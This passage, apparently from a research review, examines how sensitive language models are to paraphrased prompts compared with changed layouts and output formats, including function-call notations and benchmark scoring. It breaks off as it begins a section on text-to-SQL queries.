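OLMo-7B-Base was more than twice as sensitive to layout as Llama-2-7b-chat, but less than half as sensitive to paraphrase. A difference in general stability can't explain this result, and sampling error is unlikely to explain it with 5,000 requests. Both models were sensitive to both changes, however, so the difference is one of degree. The sensitivity index, POSIX, also ignores whether an answer is right, so a model could score badly without losing any accuracy.

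For output format, the figures from Salinas and Morstatter look similar at first. The table gives accuracy across all 11 tasks, starting from the prompt that asks for a Python list:

| Model | Python list | XML instead | Python list, reworded as a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 41.8% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama-13B | 57.7% | 54.7% | 54.4% |
| Llama-70B | 65.0% | 56.2% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.6% | 74.4% | 78.3% |

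Llama-70B lost 8.8 points when it had to write XML but only 0.7 when the request was reworded. Llama-7B's score changed by only 1.9 points with XML but rose by 7.6 with the rewording. However, Llama-7B did no better than random guessing with the original prompt. Guessing would score about 42% overall, since eight of the tasks have two possible answers, one has three, one has four and one asks for a number. Llama-7B's improvement with the rewording may mean only that it began to follow the instructions.

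That leaves two larger models that seem robust to wording but not to XML, which is half of a double dissociation. Even that half is based only on average accuracy under a single rewording. Salinas and Morstatter report that this rewording typically changed more individual predictions than any of their other small edits, so answers flipped in opposite directions and cancelled out in the averages.

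In Maiti and Chowdhury's experiment, rewording broke one model's JSON and changed another's labels. This shows that two effects of paraphrase can occur separately, but it doesn't separate robustness to paraphrase from robustness to format changes, because the requested format never changed. The first finding on the list therefore holds to a degree for input layout and remains only a possibility for output format.

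### Do the two losses rise and fall together across models?

If robustness were a single ability, models with a large loss from format changes should also have a large loss from paraphrase. But a high correlation between the two losses would not be enough to show a single ability, because more capable models tend to do better at most things. Seleznyov and colleagues found that the gap between the best and worst layout averaged 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B on the same ten tasks. If paraphrase losses also shrink with capability, the two losses will correlate even if they have nothing else in common.

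A low correlation is just as hard to interpret, because random measurement error lowers it. The size of this effect depends on the reliability of the measured losses, which is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between models. If the true losses of a group of models have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the random error does too, the reliability is 9/(9 + 9) = 0.5. Measured losses often have low reliability because each is a small difference between two noisy scores.

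The correlation that a researcher observes is, on average,

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{format}}\times\text{reliability}_{\text{paraphrase}}}.$$

With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, this gives

$$0.8 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.44.$$

A strong link would look like a moderate one, and with few models it might not differ significantly from zero. To correct for this, a researcher can randomly split the questions in half and correlate the models' losses on one half with their losses on the other. If the halves correlate at *r*, the full set has a reliability of 2*r*/(1 + *r*), so a correlation of one third gives 0.5. Dividing 0.44 by the square root in the formula then recovers 0.8. The correction assumes that the errors in the two losses are independent, but they aren't if both losses use the same baseline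 score. Sharing a baseline can inflate the correlation, as it did for JSON and Markdown.

Chatterjee and colleagues don't report correlations between models, but their tables contain enough data to calculate them. The spelling errors are a useful comparison because they change the words of a question, as a paraphrase does, without changing its layout.

| Requests and models | Layout and paraphrase | Spelling and paraphrase |
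|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all eight models | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| MMLU, without OLMo-7B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Alpaca, all eight models | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Alpaca, without OLMo-7B-Instruct | −0.25 | 0.26 |

In every row, sensitivity to paraphrase correlated more closely with sensitivity to spelling than with sensitivity to layout. Noise in the paraphrase scores that hid a link with layout should also have hidden the link with spelling. The pattern therefore fits the idea that models have separate weaknesses for changed words and changed layout.

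This is still weak evidence. The eight models are four base models and their tuned versions, and one of them, OLMo-7B-Instruct, accounts for much of the link with spelling. Even if all eight were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the layout-paraphrase correlation on MMLU would run from about −0.4 to 0.9, which includes both no correlation and a very strong one.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, which is a better basis for a correlation. They ran an agent on the original tasks, then on paraphrased instructions and separately on altered data, and divided each new accuracy by the original one. An agent that scores 80% originally, 76% with paraphrases and 72% with altered data would get 0.95 for prompt robustness and 0.90 for environment robustness. The formula caps scores at 1, so an agent whose accuracy improves after a change gets the same score as one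 whose accuracy stays the same.

The researchers average these two scores with a third, for resistance to faults such as tools that time out. An agent with 0.95 for prompts and 0.65 for the environment therefore gets the same average as one with the scores reversed. The researchers chose to measure the two abilities separately, but that doesn't itself show that the abilities are separate. Testing this would require correlating the two scores across the models and correcting for noise.

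Even then, the result would mostly concern data the agent reads. One change, renaming a tool's parameter, also affects the output, because the agent has to write the new name in its function call. Measuring a correlation for output format itself would require testing many models on both paraphrases and output formats, and the four that Salinas and Morstatter tested are too few.

### Do the losses add up?

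A crossed design tests every combination of wording and output format on the same questions and models. The smallest version has four conditions. Suppose the results are these:

| | Free-form answer | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 80% | 72% |
| Paraphrase | 76% | ? |

JSON alone costs 8 points and the paraphrase alone costs 4. If the losses add up, the missing figure is 80 − 8 − 4 = 68%. Suppose the experiment finds 60% instead. The difference between the observed and predicted figures is the interaction:

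$$60 - (72 + 76 - 80) = -8 \text{ points}.$$

An interaction means that the effect of one change depends on the other. Here the paraphrase lowers the score by 4 points when the answer is free-form and by 12 when it must be JSON. A developer who had tested the changes separately would expect 68% with both, but the actual score is 60%.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and assume for simplicity that no change ever turns a wrong answer into a right one. Requesting JSON alone makes 8 of the correct answers wrong, and paraphrasing alone makes 4 wrong. If these are 12 different answers and combining the changes causes no further errors, 68 answers remain correct. If the 4 are among the 8, 72 remain correct, which would suggest that the same answers are vulnerable to both changes. If only 60 remain correct, at least 8 answers were right under each change alone but wrong under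 both together. Limited capacity could produce this result, if interpreting an unfamiliar wording left the model with less capacity for following the format.

If the losses from the format change and the paraphrase add up, that would therefore be evidence against a shared weakness of this kind. It wouldn't prove that the mechanisms are separate, because one mechanism might fail on different questions depending on the change. An interaction between the two changes wouldn't prove that there is only one ability either, since two separate abilities can affect the same answer.

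The predicted accuracy under both changes also depends on whether losses are added or multiplied. One could argue that they should multiply, since JSON keeps 90% of the correct answers and the paraphrase keeps 95%. That predicts 80% × 0.90 × 0.95 = 68.4%, close to the 68% predicted by adding the losses. The difference is much greater when losses are large. If each change alone cut accuracy from 80% to 40%, adding the losses would predict 0% and multiplying would predict 20%. An observed accuracy of 15% would be above the first prediction and below the second, so the direction of the interaction would depend on which one was used.

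Strict scoring can create an interaction between paraphrase and output format that has nothing to do with the content of the answers. Suppose a paraphrase leaves every answer right but makes a fifth of the JSON outputs impossible to parse. Strict scoring will show a large loss from the paraphrase in JSON and none in free form, because free-form answers don't have to parse as JSON. A crossed experiment should therefore score content accuracy leniently and report format compliance separately.

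It also needs a lot of questions, since an interaction combines the random errors of four scores. If those errors are independent, the standard error of the interaction above would be about 9 points with 100 questions, which is larger than the interaction, and about 2.8 points with 1,000. Asking the same questions in all four conditions usually reduces the standard error further.

Salinas and Morstatter did not fill in this table in their main results, because they reworded only the prompts that asked for a Python list. In an appendix, they repeated their variations without specifying an output format. The two sets of runs together cover all four conditions for one format (a Python list) and one rewording, so their outputs could provide a first estimate.

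Two large datasets vary both wording and format. Habba and colleagues built DOVE to measure the joint effects of changes to the prompt. It contains more than 250 million prompt variations and model outputs, all publicly available, which is ample for testing whether wording interacts with layout. Liu and colleagues wrote each of 11,842 questions as multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended, with three wordings of each. But they count a question as solved in a given type if the model answers at least two of the three wordings correctly. This scoring removes most of the effect of wording before the question types are compared, so the published scores can't be used to detect an interaction, although the individual answers could be.

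We therefore still do not know whether the losses from paraphrase and from output format are additive, although this is probably the easiest of the four questions to settle.

### Does training against one kind of change help with the other?

If training a model on many output formats made it steadier across formats but no steadier under paraphrase, the two kinds of robustness would be separable in practice, whatever their causes. This evidence would be convincing only if the training also worked on formats and tasks the model had not seen, and if the model's robustness to paraphrase had room to improve.

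Seleznyov and colleagues trained eight open models on prompts with varied punctuation, capitals, spacing and option labels, and tested them on 52 tasks. For each model, they compared the gap between its best and worst layouts after training with the gap when it was instead given two worked examples in the prompt. Training narrowed the gap significantly for one model, widened it for one and made no significant difference for six, although it raised accuracy. Training therefore produced hardly any gain in robustness that could have carried over to paraphrase, and they did not test paraphrases.

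A correction without any training worked better, narrowing the gap for six of the eight models. It averages the log-probability that the model gives each label over a batch of questions and subtracts that average before choosing an answer:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left[\log p(y\mid x) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log p(y\mid x_i)\right].$$

If a layout biases the model toward option A on every question, the subtraction removes that bias. Its success suggests that much of the harm from layout comes from biases that apply across all questions. Applying the same correction to reworded prompts would easily test whether paraphrase causes harm in the same way.

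The clearest result comes from Chatterjee and colleagues, who trained two base models on FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions. The table gives POSIX before and after:

| Model and requests | Layout changes | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, MMLU | 1.120 → 0.229 | 0.160 → 0.163 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 1.222 → 0.668 | 0.108 → 0.187 |
| Llama-2-7b, Alpaca | 0.202 → 0.166 | 0.252 → 0.267 |
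| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 0.217 → 0.163 | 0.242 → 0.278 |

Sensitivity to layout fell in all four cases, by as much as 80%, while sensitivity to paraphrase stayed level or rose. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that FLAN reduced sensitivity to layout on MMLU because it contains many multiple-choice questions and varied templates. Llama's paraphrase score of 0.160 could have fallen much further, since adding a single worked example to the prompt lowered it to 0.035.

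The effect of that worked example is also the best evidence that the two kinds of robustness are not completely separate. Adding it lowered sensitivity to both layout and paraphrase in all four models that Chatterjee and colleagues tested this way on MMLU. For Mistral-7B, the layout score fell from 1.222 to 0.200 and the paraphrase score from 0.108 to 0.046. The example probably helps because it shows what an answer should look like. Without one, a base model may respond to one version of a question with a letter and to another with the start of a sentence, and any change to the prompt can switch it between the two.

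A result from Seleznyov and colleagues supports this explanation. When Gemma 2 9B had to write its answer and the scorer looked for an exact match, the standard deviation of its accuracy across layouts was about 16 points. When the researchers instead took the permitted answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, the standard deviation was 1.5 points. Most of this model's apparent sensitivity to layout therefore came from having to write the answer in the expected form. Paraphrases can also disturb the form of an answer, so the two kinds of robustness probably overlap here.

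Liu and colleagues test transfer in the other direction, from wording to question type, in their multi-format training experiments. They measure robustness as the share of questions a model solves in all four types, out of those it solves in at least one. Training GLM4-9B on all four types raised robustness from 15.8% to 21.3%, while robustness fell to 14.8% in a control model trained only on multiple-choice questions, each in three wordings. For Llama-3.1-8B, robustness rose from 10.0% to 14.9% with all four types and fell to 9.1% with multiple choice alone.

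So training on different wordings did not make these models more consistent across question types. The paper does not report whether it made them more consistent across wordings, so the two effects can't be compared. The robustness measure also depends heavily on difficulty, because a model can't solve more questions in all four types than it solves in the hardest one. GLM4-9B initially solved only 24.8% of fill-in-the-blank questions, so training that only makes it better at those will look like a gain in consistency.

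Sadrieh and Štefánik trained four models on 48 datasets, using several prompt templates for each, and tested them on 11 datasets with new types of task. One method adds a penalty whenever two templates lead to different output probabilities. For both Llama models, this method brought the probabilities closer together than any other on held-out questions from the training datasets. The advantage disappeared on the new tasks, and for the smaller Llama the method became the worst of those that trained on several templates. Robustness training can therefore fail to carry over to new tasks even when the kind of change stays the same, so a failure to carry over from format to paraphrase would not by itself show that the two are different abilities.

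None of the methods came close to eliminating the gap between the best and worst templates. Averaged over the models, the gap was still 40% to 57% of performance, depending on the method.

For input layout, then, some evidence suggests that training can improve one kind of robustness without improving the other, although FLAN was not meant to train layout alone. For output format, researchers could start by testing ChatGPT on paraphrased questions before and after the training that Long and colleagues used to nearly eliminate its variation across answer wrappers. This would show whether that training also improves robustness to paraphrase.

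### Evidence from inside the models

Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model as it processes a prompt, could address the question more directly. If a model represents the required format separately from the content of its answer, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other.

Sadrieh and Štefánik provide some indirect evidence. During training, each batch of examples produces an update that raises some of the model's parameters and lowers others. They calculated each template's update separately and found that different templates' updates moved 57% to 64% of parameters in opposite directions. This conflict was strongest in the earliest layers. The updates were still fairly similar overall, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

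They also examined a training method that pulls together the model's internal representations of equivalent prompts and pushes apart those of prompts that look alike but mean different things. When they measured the representations at the answer, the method separated the two groups by 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.063 for any other method. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had an answer to process, its advantage shrank to 0.03 or less on the Qwen models and vanished on the Llama models. The models had learned to group prompts that came with their answers, but not to recognise two prompts as the same request without those answers.

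These measurements show that the way a prompt is presented affects a model's internal processing from an early stage. They can't show whether wording and format affect it differently, because the templates change wording, structure and option order together. To separate the two effects, the same analysis could be run on one set of prompts that varies only the wording and another that varies only the requested output format. If the updates agreed within each set but conflicted between the sets, that would be good evidence that the model handles the two kinds of change separately.

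## What goes wrong when an agent must emit function-call arguments?

An agent is a program in which a language model can act as well as reply, for example by searching for flights or sending email. To act, the model writes a function call, which names a tool and gives values for its arguments. The request is in ordinary language, but the call must follow an exact notation, and changing the wording of the request or the notation can lead to errors. In experiments, rewording a request mostly affects whether the agent makes the call and which argument values it chooses. Changing the notation can cause errors in writing the call and can also change how often the model calls a tool.

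### The steps of a function call

Suppose a travel assistant has two tools, `search_flights` and `book_flight`, and on Wednesday 7 October 2026 a user writes "Find the cheapest flight to Oslo on Friday". The model has to decide whether to call a tool or just reply, choose a function, and fill in its arguments. It must also serialise the call, which means writing it in the notation that the receiving program reads. In JSON, the result might be:

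```
{"name": "search_flights",
 "arguments": {"destination": "Oslo", "date": "2026-10-09", "sort_by": "price"}}
```

A paraphrase or a format change could in principle disturb any of these steps:

| Step | What a paraphrase can do | What a format change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to call | "I still need a cheap way to get to Oslo on Friday" may get a sympathetic reply and no search | A new notation for calls may make the model call less often |
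| Choose the function | "Get me the cheapest Friday flight to Oslo" may lead to a booking | Having to list every tool with YES or NO may change the choice |
| Fill the arguments | "OSL" in the request may replace "Oslo" in the call | A rule such as "dates must be YYYY-MM-DD" adds a way to fail |
| Serialise the call | A reworded instruction may lead the model to leave out brackets | Python code brings different syntax errors from JSON |

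Maiti and Chowdhury's experiment already showed the last effect of paraphrase, although their models produced classification results and did not call tools.

### Scoring calls by their syntax trees

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe the most widely used test of function calling. It includes single calls, several calls at once, and cases where the model should not call anything. For many of the questions, the scorer does not run the function. It parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram of the call's parts, and compares each part with a stored answer:

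```
search_flights
├── destination = "Oslo"      accepted: "Oslo", "Oslo, Norway"
├── date = "2026-10-09"       accepted: "2026-10-09"
└── sort_by = "price"         accepted: "price"
```

Two calls that differ only in spacing or in the order of named arguments have the same content in their trees, so they get the same score. This is an improvement on comparing raw text, and it lets the benchmark cover thousands of functions without connecting to any of them. If *f* is the chosen function, *f*\* the right one, *a<sub>k</sub>* the value of argument *k* and *V<sub>k</sub>* its list of accepted values, the score for a simple call is

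$$\text{score} = \mathbf{1}[f=f^*]\prod_k \mathbf{1}[a_k\in V_k].$$

The score is zero if any argument value is outside its list of accepted values or if the scorer cannot parse the call, so a single number combines format compliance with content accuracy. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* page lists format sensitivity among the things the benchmark's fourth version tests.

### Paraphrase and the values of arguments

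The lists of accepted values matter a great deal when someone rewords the request. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model paraphrase the requests in 200 BFCL cases. One of the two researchers read 50 of the paraphrases and found none that changed the meaning or the argument values. They then compared nine models on the original and reworded requests. The relative drop in accuracy ranged from 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from 91.5% to 84.5%) to 19% for Granite 3.1 8B (from 94.5% to 77.0%).

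Most of this drop probably comes from the scoring. In one case, the paraphrase changed "Miami,Florida" to "Miami,FL" in a request for the humidity there. The models put "Miami, FL" in the location argument, and the scorer marked them wrong because its list of accepted answers contained only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". The list is also too generous, since "FL" alone doesn't identify the city a weather service would need.

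Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor report that mismatched argument values made up 70% to 90% of the errors, and they attribute most failures to the scoring method. Granite's results fit this explanation. It failed 46 of the 200 reworded cases. If the 70% to 90% range applies to Granite, 5 to 14 of those failures had some other cause, compared with 11 failures in total on the original wording. If all the mismatched values were harmless, paraphrase might have had no effect on Granite.

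But a mismatched value can cause a failure, and the researchers don't report how many of them a person would accept. A weather service that interprets place names can treat "Miami, FL" and "Miami, Florida" as the same place, but a program that uses the name as a database key will find nothing if the form is different. Exact matching is also the right test for booking codes and account numbers. Having people judge the mismatched values would show how much of the 8% to 19% remains once the acceptable ones are excluded.

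*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) ignores capitals and punctuation when scoring BFCL calls. The Miami example would still be marked wrong, because "miami fl" differs from all three accepted values.

The experiment's other change produced errors that were not due to the scoring. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor kept the original wording but added about three related functions to each case, and accuracy fell by 1% to 8%. When asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, one agent requested the whole league table and ignored a function that takes the team's name. Choosing the wrong function accounted for 23% to 56% of the failures that came from the added functions, depending on the model. About a quarter of these failures for GPT-4o mini were syntax errors, although the required notation had not changed, so a change in a model's input can also disrupt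 the syntax of its calls.

An agent can get a parameter's name wrong as well as its value. In its review of earlier work, *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) notes that wrong parameter names are a prominent failure on HammerBench, a test for assistants on mobile phones.

### Format rules inside an argument

A call can be valid JSON and still contain a badly formatted value. *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (Skripko, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called IFEval-FC. Each of its 750 cases gives the model one function and includes a format rule, such as a ban on punctuation, in the description of one argument. The user's request doesn't mention the rule, so the model has to find it in the description and convert the value to match. A program checks whether the value follows the rule, but not whether its content is right.

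No model scored above 80% overall. The table gives the share of cases in which six of them followed four of the rules:

| Model | JSON | Python list | In quotation marks | Word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 94% | 46% | 90% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 58% | 98% | 88% | 82% |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 0% | 84% | 56% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30% | 92% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 90% | 70% | 94% |
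| GigaChat 2 Max | 0% | 24% | 36% | 18% |

o4-mini wrote 84% of the Python lists correctly and none of the JSON strings. The gap is too large to be chance, even though the percentages imply only about 50 cases per rule. Every model in the study did better on Python lists than on JSON, so succeeding with one notation inside an argument is no guarantee of succeeding with the other.

JSON inside an argument may be unusually difficult because the call itself is already JSON. The inner quotation marks each need a backslash so that the parser does not take them for the end of the value:

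```
{"note": "{\"city\": \"Oslo\"}"}
```

A Python list can use single quotation marks, which need no backslash. A model might also write a nested object where the function expects text. Skripko does not explain the zeros, but Claude 3 Haiku, a much older and smaller model than o4-mini, scored 62%. Complete failure by the more capable model probably comes from one systematic error, in the model or in how its output reached the scorer, rather than dozens of separate mistakes.

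This also affects the headline result that no model exceeded 80%. o4-mini averaged 79.9% over the 15 rules, but would have averaged about 86% without the JSON rule.

The overall scores also depend on how Skripko selected the cases. The benchmark leaves out tasks for which models never called the function, tasks they easily got right every time, and whole types of rule on which most models scored 90% to 100%. This makes it better at separating models, but a score of 80% doesn't mean that they format ordinary arguments correctly 80% of the time. Also, few real functions would specify the number of commas in a value.

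A system message told every model to call a function every time and never ask for clarification. Skripko added it because recent Claude models often asked the user about details such as an unfamiliar format. The message lets the test isolate argument formatting fairly well, but the test does not measure how models decide whether to call a function. In a real booking system, asking the user a question could be better than guessing.

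### Requests that the agent does not act on

When an agent can choose not to call a function, rewording a request can reduce how much of the work it completes. In *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote requests to email assistants in different styles, such as more formally or as hints. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Terra on two sets of tasks that require tools. ToolTalk has 50 conversations, and an agent passes one only if it makes every required call and takes no incorrect action. The 90 WorkBench tasks are scored on whether the agent leaves a simulated workplace in the right state.

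| Wording | ToolTalk conversations passed | WorkBench tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | −22.4 points | −10.7 points |
| Formal | −13.9 points | −12.2 points |
| Casual | −4.0 points | −0.4 points |
| Verbose | −4.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Concise | −9.0 points | +4.1 points |

The losses for indirect and formal requests are statistically significant on both benchmarks. Those on ToolTalk (p < 0.001) would remain significant after correcting for the 42 comparisons in the main results table. The loss for concise requests on ToolTalk (p = 0.010) would not. Casual and verbose requests have no significant effect on either benchmark.

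When requests were reworded, agents mainly left out required actions. On ToolTalk, the share of required calls that the agent made fell by 11.3 percentage points with indirect requests and 10.3 with formal ones, while the rate of incorrect actions did not change significantly. A drop of this size can reduce the share of completed conversations even more. If a conversation needs four calls and each succeeds independently, lowering the success rate per call from 85% to 75% lowers the chance that all four succeed from 52% to 32%.

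On WorkBench, formal and indirect wording caused different failures. Formal wording raised the share of tasks with no tool call from 0.4% to 12.2%, an increase that nearly matches the fall in accuracy. It also lowered the share of tasks with unwanted changes from 8.9% to 4.8%, as one would expect when the agent does less. With indirect wording, the agent nearly always called a tool, but its calls matched the required ones less well.

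These are failures of robustness only if the rewritten requests still mean the same thing. Chen and colleagues kept a rewrite only if it preserved the numbers and protected details and a language model judged the request to be the same. Formal requests are the clearer case, because "I would be grateful if you could forward the invoice to Anna" is still an explicit request. The formal versions usually kept the original main verb but often moved it into a subordinate clause, like "forward" in this example, which may make the request harder for a model to recognise.

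Indirect requests are more debatable. "Anna doesn't seem to have the invoice yet" could be a request to send it or just an observation, and a careful assistant might ask before emailing anyone. Only 64 of the 90 WorkBench tasks had an indirect version that passed the checks, which suggests that unambiguous hints are hard to write. Some of the loss on indirect requests may therefore be reasonable caution, although the researchers' checks make it unlikely that caution explains all of it.

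Indirect wording also lowered other models' scores on ToolTalk. GPT-5.4 mini lost 19.7 points and Kimi K2.6 lost 14.3. Formal wording lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by 16.7 points, but Kimi K2.6's loss of 3.5 was not significant.

### Is "discuss" a paraphrase of "write"?

Changing a single verb can change whether a model calls a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B received pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb. It began its output with the token that opens a tool call when the verb was one like "write", and began an ordinary reply when it was one like "discuss". All 500 pairs showed this switch because Gong and colleagues had selected them for it in order to study its mechanism, so the 100% rate doesn't measure how often the switch occurs.

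By the definition used so far, this swap is not a paraphrase, because someone who asks to discuss a function wants an explanation rather than code. A model that replies in words to that request, and calls a tool when asked to write the function, has handled both requests correctly. Gong and colleagues describe verbs like "discuss" as requests for a text response. Their result is evidence of sensitivity to meaning, which a good agent needs.

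The study is still useful because it locates the decision inside the model. The researchers recorded the model's internal activations at layer 24, just before its first output token, and averaged the difference between the two versions of each prompt:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left[h(x_i^{\text{write}})-h(x_i^{\text{discuss}})\right],$$

where *h* is the list of activations for a prompt. Adding this average difference to the "discuss" prompts made the model start a tool call, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts prevented one. The same difference worked in long customer-service conversations with many tools. Adding it there produced calls at 70% of the points where the model had replied in text, while a random change of the same size produced none.

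Researchers could investigate the email results by measuring how far formal and indirect requests shift a model's activations along the same direction. If a formal request with the same meaning moved them towards the "discuss" side, the decision to call a function would depend on style as well as meaning.

Gong and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to find out what makes a model call tools. The explanation of the call notation had the largest effect. Without it, Qwen3-8B almost never called a tool. With it alone, the model almost always did, whichever kind of verb the request used. Adding descriptions of the available tools made the kind of verb matter. Instructions about how to write a call can therefore affect whether the model makes one, so these two steps are not fully separate. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) similarly reports that small changes to the prompt's format can noticeably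 alter whether a model judges that it needs a tool.

### Changing the notation of the call

The accuracy losses found when models solve mathematics problems in JSON may not carry over to function calls. Lee and colleagues warn against extending the findings of *The Format Tax* to function calling. The formats they tested changed only how an answer looked, whereas the constraints on a function call can encode what makes it correct. For example, if the schema allows only "price" or "duration" in `sort_by`, constrained decoding rules out every other value, including wrong ones the model might otherwise have written. The effect of notation on function calls therefore needs its own experiments.

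The best-known alternative to JSON is program code. In the 2024 CodeAct study, agents acted by writing Python, which can combine several calls in one script. According to Patel and colleagues, CodeAct raised success on tasks with several tools by up to 20% and needed 30% fewer turns.

Patel and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2026, with 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic and 309 BFCL questions. Each model answered once with JSON calls and once with a Python script. These are seven of the results:

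| Model | JSON calls | Python calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |

Python did at least as well as JSON for 11 of the 14 models. The other three lost 20 to 27 points with Python, and all made the same mistake. They wrote the two characters `\n` where a script needed a new line, so Python rejected any script longer than one line. They may have chosen the right functions and arguments in many cases, but a script that doesn't run scores zero. This is the clearest example of a change in notation harming only the last step, serialising the call.

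The paper says that success with Python depends on a model's generation and describes the three failing models as older, but only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are. The third, GPT-5.4 mini, came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, neither of which did worse with Python. A newer release evidently does not guarantee that a model can handle a different notation.

The gains of more than 10 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra are too large to be chance, but they may not come only from how the calls were written. The Python version also described the tools in Python instead of JSON, so the input format changed along with the output format. When a task needed many calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop JSON calls at around 70, but its Python scripts still made every call at 100.

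The paper's results on chains of calls, where one call depends on the result of another, are harder to apply to real systems. The Python functions only returned their own arguments, so the model had to work out the intermediate results itself, which is possible for the area of a square but not for the price of a flight.

### Calls in ordinary language

Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, replaced JSON calls with a plain list in which the model writes YES or NO beside each tool's name. Across ten models, the share of cases in which the model selected exactly the right tools rose from 69.1% to 87.5%. Every model improved, but Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout account for nearly half of the average gain.

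This is weaker evidence against JSON than it looks. The new prompt told the model to think first, gave it an example of the output, made it consider each tool in turn, and left the reply to the user for a separate step. Any of these could improve the choice of tools even if the notation stayed the same. A fairer test would use the same separate step and ask for the YES or NO decisions in JSON. The tools also took no arguments, so the experiment covers only the first two steps of a call and a very simple form of the last.

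The study does have the crossed design that most research on wording and format lacks. Johnson and colleagues also had GPT-5 nano rewrite the system prompts and the descriptions of the tools, and tested both notations with both versions:

| | Original prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| JSON calls | 68.4% | 69.9% |
| YES/NO list | 89.6% | 85.3% |

Rewording lowered accuracy with the YES/NO list but not with JSON. This interaction put the reworded YES/NO prompts 5.8 points below the 91.1% expected if the effects of notation and wording simply added up.

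This interaction may not mean much. The 6,400 trials come from only 32 different user messages, and the researchers don't test whether the interaction could be due to chance. They had also written the original YES/NO prompt with care, so a rewrite by a small model could easily make it worse. The users' messages stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't measure how paraphrasing a request affects performance with either notation.

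Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, asked six open models questions about molecules, graphs and other subjects, each worded in five ways. The models had tools that could often supply the answer, and they called these tools by writing lines of plain text. Three model families also used native calling, the structured notation that their developers trained them on.

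In one example, researchers asked Qwen3-8B to count the non-hydrogen atoms in a molecule, wording the question five ways. With four of the wordings, the model called the atom-counting tool and answered correctly. With the fifth, which put the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. When the researchers included the tool's result in the prompt, it answered all five correctly.

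The same pattern appears in the averages for molecules. Phi-4 scored 98% when it received the tool's result and 75% when it had to call the tool. A model's accuracy with a given wording *w* is

$$\text{accuracy}(w)=a_0+c_w(a_1-a_0),$$

where *c<sub>w</sub>* is how often it calls a tool, *a*<sub>1</sub> its accuracy when it does and *a*<sub>0</sub> its accuracy when it doesn't. (The two accuracies can also vary with the wording, but this example keeps them fixed.) If a model is right 95% of the time with a call and 45% without one, a wording that cuts its calls from 90% to 60% lowers its accuracy from 90% to 75%. Every call it makes could be perfectly formed.

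Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much the gap between two models changed across the wordings. If model A leads model B by 10 points with one wording and trails by 7 with another, the spread is 17 points. The median spread on molecule questions was also 17 points with plain-text calls, compared with 2 points when the prompt supplied the tool's result. With native calling, they found no sign that tools increased the spread on these questions.

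So wording mattered less with native calls than with plain-text calls, as in Johnson and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that developers train models to make native calls in response to many different requests, while a model relies more on the prompt when it has to use an unfamiliar notation. If so, robustness to wording depends partly on the output format.

But notation can't be the whole explanation. Changing the description of the tools also removed the extra spread on molecules, even though the calls stayed in plain text. And when the tools returned only intermediate results that the model had to combine into an answer, wording affected the comparisons even with native calls.

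## What goes wrong when an agent must emit database queries?

To answer a question from a database, an agent usually has to write a query in SQL, the standard language for databases made up of tables. Researchers call this task text-to-SQL. The worst errors are easy to miss because a query can run without an error message and still return the wrong rows. Rewording the question or asking for a different version of SQL can cause such an error.

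### From a question to a query

Suppose a travel company has a table called `airlines`, in which `city` is where each airline has its head office:

| id | name | city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fjordair | Bergen |
| 2 | Northline | Oslo |

It also has a table called `flights`:

| airline_id | destination | departure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oslo | 2026-03-02 |
| 2 | Paris | 2026-05-10 |

A user asks "Which airlines had flights in 2026 with Oslo as their destination?" The model has to match "airlines" to `airlines.name`, "destination" to `flights.destination` and "in 2026" to `flights.departure`, a step called schema linking. Since these columns are in different tables, it then needs a join, which pairs each flight with its airline, and filters for the city and year. In SQLite, a small database system that most benchmarks use, the query could be:

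```
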